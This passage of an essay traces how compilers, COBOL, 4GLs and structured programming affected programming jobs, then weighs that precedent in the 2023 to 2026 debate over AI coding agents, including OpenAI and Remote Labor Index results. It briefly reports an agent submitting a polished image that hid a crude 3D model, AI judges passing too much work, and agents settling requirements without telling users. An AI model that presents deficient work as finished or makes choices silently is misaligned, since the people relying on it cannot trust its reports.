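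Employers did some of that too. Falling hardware prices also helped the languages spread, because cheaper machine time made slow but convenient languages affordable. New uses appeared as well. Of the 132 computer sites that Critchlow and colleagues surveyed about their plans, 12 expected to start or expand business forecasting. Eight of those expected no effect on staff, and four thought they would need more programmers and analysts.

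To isolate the effect of high-level languages, a researcher would need two groups of employers with similar computers and similar work, only one of which used compilers. Backus's 1958 survey came close, because some installations relied on FORTRAN much more than others, but it did not track their staff. Soon nearly everyone used compilers, leaving no comparison group. The record shows that high-level languages did not cause a lasting collapse in employment, but not whether there would have been more or fewer programmers without them.

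### What happened to the coders

One job, that of the coder, did disappear. In the late 1940s Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann wrote what became the standard textbooks on programming, which divided the work into six steps. A scientist, usually a man, was to do the first five, from stating the problem mathematically to planning how the machine would carry out the calculation. A coder was to do the sixth, writing out the steps in a form the machine could read. On ENIAC, an early electronic computer, the coders were almost all women. Ensmenger and Aspray write in *Software as Labor Process* that this division broke down. Coders often had to redo the analysis before they could finish the code, and some scientists ended up leaving them most or all of the six steps.

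Paschell and Willis still listed "coding clerk" as a separate occupation in 1958, for someone who converted a programmer's instructions into machine language, but they noted that many companies employed none because their programmers also did the coding. By the time of Critchlow and colleagues' study, the job was no longer on the Bureau's list of computer occupations. Compilers took over much of what a coding clerk did, but they don't fully explain the job's disappearance, because employers were already merging the two jobs while compilers were new. The 2010 classification still lists "computer language coder" as an example of a computer programmer.

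Some hard-won skills also lost their value. On machines whose memory was a rotating magnetic drum, a good programmer placed each instruction where it would be passing under the reading head when the computer needed it. Faster memory made this unnecessary, and compilers took over much of the other work of adapting programs to the machine.

Easier languages did not make the occupation easier to enter, at least as measured by degrees. In the 1950s companies often picked employees who knew the accounts and taught them to program. Paschell and Willis reported that companies preferred men because they expected women to leave when they married or had children. Just over a third of the programmers in Critchlow and colleagues' survey had a bachelor's degree. Beckhusen reported that in 2014, 21% of programmers and 33% of software developers had at least a master's. Women made up 16% of IT workers in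 1970, 31% in 1990 and 25% in 2014.

### Did managers deskill programmers?

In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), the sociologist Philip Kraft argued that managers were turning programming into routine work so that they could use cheaper, less skilled people and keep them under control. He thought their main tool was structured programming, in which programmers built everything from a few standard patterns and avoided free jumps like COBOL's GO TO. Kraft compared it to the conveyor belt. In his view, a few specialists would advise management while most programmers carried out small tasks that others had planned.

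Growing employment doesn't refute the claim that programming became less skilled, since an occupation can grow while requiring less skill. Programmers' rising qualifications are somewhat stronger evidence against it, but degrees became more common in general, and a graduate can still end up in a routine job.

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of structured programming, wrote a scathing review, *A book review* (Dijkstra, 1978), in which he complained that Kraft offered almost no evidence. Kraft had written that managers routinely replaced experienced programmers with cheap young ones. Dijkstra could not believe that any manager he had met would be so foolish when competent people were scarce, though he admitted that he might never have met an average manager. He also checked an article that Kraft had quoted as a sign of progress towards doing without most programmers, and found nothing in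 it to support the claim.

Dijkstra thought that machines had taken over the tedious clerical work and left the hard parts. People had also become more ambitious about what they wanted computers to do, so the profession needed more intellectual sophistication than before. He accepted that older programmers without much training might have trouble finding work, but because the job had become too difficult for them rather than too simple. This fits what happened to the coding clerk. But Dijkstra had no survey either and relied on the managers he knew, and his objection to Kraft's evidence is stronger than the evidence for his own explanation.

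Ensmenger and Aspray take Kraft's account of managers' motives more seriously. They argue that companies saw programming as a labour problem, and that high-level languages and structured programming reflected worries about how to find, train and manage programmers. In the 1960s the shortage of programmers was so bad that service bureaus in New York gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release. Staff turnover in the industry was close to 25% a year. Managers also complained that programmers were arrogant and refused to account for their time.

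General Electric claimed that its G-WIZ compiler would eliminate the need for programmers by letting managers write their own programs. IBM advertised its language PL/I with "Susie Meyers", a young woman in a miniskirt who had never programmed before and could now handle both business and scientific work. The advertisement also promised existing programmers a brighter future.

Ensmenger and Aspray disagree with Kraft about whether any of this worked. They think he read the management literature as fact, when much of it described what managers wished for. Employers were still complaining about a shortage of capable programmers in the 1990s, after decades of methods meant to make such people unnecessary. This is good evidence that managers failed to make skilled programmers dispensable, though they may still have made many ordinary jobs duller. Ensmenger and Aspray admit that historians know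 very little about what typical programmers did all day or what they thought of it, because most of the surviving literature gives the employer's side.

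## How the precedent is used in the debate about AI coding, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh published an essay called "The End of Programming" in Communications of the ACM. He compared programmers to dinosaurs waiting for a meteor and expected AI systems to write most software, according to *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, a later article in the magazine. The analyst Joe McKendrick replied almost immediately with an essay called "It's the end of programming as we know it — again". He listed CASE tools and 4GLs among the technologies that had promised to automate programmers' grunt work or hand it to users, according to Slashdot's *Analyst Mocks the Idea That It's 'The End of Programming' Again*. People have made versions of his argument ever since.

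### The argument from precedent

Tim O'Reilly (2025), who publishes programming books, made an economic version of the argument in *The End of Programming as We Know It*. He lists several earlier ends of programming, such as when compilers spared most programmers from writing assembly language and when Windows spared them from writing low-level code for printers and modems. Each time, software became easier to make, its price fell, people found more uses for it, and the number of programmers grew. O'Reilly then supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive. If there are also twenty times as many places where a program would be useful, the world will need twice as many programmers.

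Schwab (2025), in *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969*, bases his argument more on the nature of the work. His example is a shop that has to check its stock, take a payment and email a confirmation. This sounds simple, but somebody has to decide what should happen if another order has reserved the last item, the customer pays only part of the price, or the email service is down. They have to do this whether they are writing COBOL or prompting an AI. This is close to what Brooks called essential difficulty. Schwab's history is less reliable. He dates COBOL to the late 1960s and 1970s, about a decade late, and says it was meant to let business analysts write their own programs, whereas its designers mostly had inexperienced programmers in mind.

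Dave Thomas, who co-wrote the 2001 Agile Manifesto, draws on a different precedent, the "waterfall" projects of the 1970s to 1990s. In *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, Thomas (2025) describes how each group of people turned the previous group's specification into a more detailed one, with coding near the end. Small misunderstandings grew at every step. He cites a 1995 industry report in which almost a third of projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and on budget. He attributes these failures to people not knowing what they want. The agile remedy was to build in small steps and keep asking them. He fears that companies will now give an AI a partial description and run whatever comes back. He thinks it is mad to let the AI write the tests as well, presumably because the tests would repeat the same misunderstanding.

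Thomas is right that a better code generator doesn't fix a bad request. But his remedy takes less time with a faster tool, because a customer who gets a working version the same afternoon can see what is wrong with it and ask again.

*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a teacher in a computer science department, separates the chore of writing code from the mission of deciding exactly what a program should do and taking responsibility for that decision. Each new tool took over some of the chore but none of the mission. The post reproduces a September 1987 clipping from the Israeli newspaper *Maariv*, headlined "programming, a profession with no future". In it, a specialist attributes this to 4GLs and application generators, and mentions American studies showing that fewer students were choosing computer science. The clipping is a good warning against confident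 predictions. But if INPUT's estimate was roughly right, the tools of the 1980s saved about 12% of the cost of a system, so the failure of a prediction about them is weak evidence about a tool that saves much more.

The 1950s can also serve as a warning to people who doubt AI. Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* describes assembly programmers who insisted that a compiler could never match their code, until FORTRAN proved them wrong soon afterwards. Haldar adds that high-level languages led to an explosion in demand for programmers. That claim is harder to support than the one about whether a new tool will work, because computers were getting much cheaper in the same years, which could also have raised demand.

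### The case against the comparison

*Large language models and the end of programming*, the slides for a talk in May (Welsh, 2023), puts FORTRAN first in a list of attempts to make programming easier that had done nothing to improve matters. The list also includes Malbolge, a language designed to be almost impossible to use, so Welsh wasn't being entirely serious. He complained that all these languages still relied on people to write, maintain and understand the code, and that people are bad at all three.

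Welsh also compared costs. He estimated that an American software engineer cost $1,200 per working day and produced about 100 lines of code. He assumed ten tokens per line (tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies charge) and a price of two cents per thousand tokens, and concluded that an AI would do the same work for 12 cents. His assumptions actually give two cents. His bigger mistake was to treat 100 lines of code as everything an engineer does in a day. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That is twice the daily cost of Welsh's engineer, though the agents do far more than write 100 lines.

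In 2023, even Welsh expected future software teams to have a human product manager who specified the software, an AI that wrote the code and a human who reviewed it. But he also expected that programming would shrink to a few specialised occupations and that anyone who could express themselves in ordinary language would be able to build software.

By 2026 the argument was more about the speed of automation. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) asks what happens if the economy gets better at automating cognitive work much faster than at creating new work. He is writing about office work in general, but the question matters for programmers too. Coding clerks disappeared when employers were desperate for programmers, so a related occupation was growing.

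What the AI companies say they are making supports a stronger version of the case for programmers in particular. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would presumably also take over some of the decisions, which nobody expected of a compiler.

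The history is reassuring only if demand for software grows at least as fast as productivity, the extra work goes to people instead of more AI agents, and employers still need people to specify, design and check programs.

### Specifying, designing and checking

A compiler starts from an exact text, such as `A = B + C*D`, which fully specifies the arithmetic. Someone who asks an AI coding agent to add returns to a shop's website leaves much undecided, such as how long customers have to return an order, who pays the postage and what happens to a discount on the original order. The agent may ask about these details or settle them without telling the user. It then designs the change, writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and makes corrections.

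A compiler turns the same FORTRAN program into the same machine code every time, so programmers could learn to trust it and stop reading the output. An agent may produce two different programs from the same request, so somebody has to check that it made acceptable choices, a job compilers never created. But the automated share *s* in the savings formula, which was a little over half in IBM's breakdown and 15% in INPUT's, could now approach 100%.

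OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without any human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November follow-up to its September report, groups the tasks by how long a person would need:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but OpenAI cautioned that they may reflect changes in what researchers delegated rather than better agents. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This counts against the idea that writing code is the easy part to automate. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

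According to the September report, people still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and to limit further progress, which is what the savings formula predicts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that models' abilities in AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

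The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients paid for. It has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture and animation, totaling more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5% when Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Software is only one of the fields, so the score for programming alone could be quite different. Each project comes with a written brief, so someone has already found out what the client wants.

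Checking the work was hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with human judges on older models. On two newer models it passed far too many projects, 17.9% compared with 6.3% for human judges on one model, and 18.8% compared with 8.3% on the other. In one project, an agent submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, but a judge had to open the file to see this. Still, agents produced better work when a second agent criticised each draft and sent it back, so AI was already doing some of the checking.

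Models look weaker when they have to find the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research projects, and the two best averaged 65% on the marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

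The old promise that non-programmers would write programs is closer to being true. In 2025 O'Reilly quoted Addy Osmani of Google, who had noticed that non-programmers could get an impressive demonstration from an AI but got stuck on the last 30% of a complex program because they didn't know enough to debug it. Agents now do much of their own debugging, so the 30% figure is out of date. But a non-programmer can still fail to notice that a program does the wrong thing, as happened with the 4GL report that discounted the wrong sales.

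So there are good reasons to expect people to keep handling requirements and review, and to remain responsible for the result, for now, but it's unclear how many people that will take. Welsh's product manager and reviewer could supervise ten AIs as easily as one if they can check the work quickly enough. A commenter under Thomas's article thought AI would still replace jobs because fewer engineers could now produce the same results.

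### Whether demand grows fast enough

The usual answer to that commenter is that people will want more results. In O'Reilly's example, productivity rises tenfold and opportunities twentyfold, which implies a demand elasticity of about 1.3. He assumes this number without giving evidence. If opportunities grew only fivefold, the number of programmers would halve by the same arithmetic.

O'Reilly cites Bessen and says that employment begins to fall only when demand is satisfied, and he thinks programming is far from that point. In Bessen's model, however, employment starts to fall as soon as the elasticity of demand drops below 1, when people may still be buying more every year. Schwab points to the backlog of software that every organisation wants and can't build. Companies also had such backlogs in 1983, and a backlog doesn't show how much of that software they would pay for.

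The size of the effect on employment depends on how productive the agents make people. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer, according to EconoTimes, was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, each is 1.67 times as productive. Employment would then rise by 29% at an elasticity of 1.5 and fall by 23% at 0.5. The researchers were guessing about a hypothetical trade, their company's staff use agents unusually heavily, and the calculation ignores what the agents cost. Even so, the effects are several times larger than any that INPUT's figures implied for 4GLs.

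None of these writers estimates the elasticity. O'Reilly does quote another remark of Osmani's, that engineers reported being dramatically more productive with AI while the software people use every day didn't seem noticeably better. That could mean that the rest of the work had not sped up along with the coding, or that the gains went into internal company software that the public never sees. The remark is one person's impression and predates the agents of 2026, so it is weak evidence either way.

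O'Reilly expects some of the new demand to be for better software, not just more of it, and compares this with film. Computers are far faster than when the first Pixar film was made, but rendering one frame of a recent Marvel film may take as long as rendering that whole film did, because studios used the extra power for details such as more realistic fur. Computers did the extra rendering, though, so the example doesn't show that the studios needed more animators.

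### Who gets the extra work

More demand creates jobs for programmers only if programmers do the work. At OpenAI, total agent running time was below total human working time until June 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI reported, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. An hour of agent running time is hardly equivalent to an hour of human work, but agents clearly accounted for much of the growth in activity. Some of this agent activity replaced help from colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall. One team stopped holding them, and its members moved on to improving other systems.

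There are signs of new paid work elsewhere too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. This may be because clients with big projects are more likely to ask for AI, and it doesn't show whether freelancers as a whole have more work.

The official job counts are too old to be much help in this debate. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics for about 1.7 million American software developers and 121,200 computer programmers in 2024. (Data USA's figure of 298,000 programmers for the same year comes from a different count.) The post says the total never stopped rising, but it gives 1.71 million developers for 2019. The statisticians changed the categories between those years, so comparing the two figures can't establish either growth or stagnation. The Bureau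 also projects 15% growth over the decade, but its 1974 forecast for programmers was probably too low, which is a reason not to rely on the new one in either direction.

Totals like these also don't show what is happening to beginners. O'Reilly agreed with the programmer Steve Yegge that AI would replace people who refused to learn the new tools, not junior and mid-level programmers as such. Thomas, writing in the same year, was distressed to see companies racing to replace developers, particularly junior ones, with AI. A company can do without beginners for a while, but if people still learn to judge code mainly by writing it, the company will eventually run short of the experienced reviewers on whom the optimists' argument depends.
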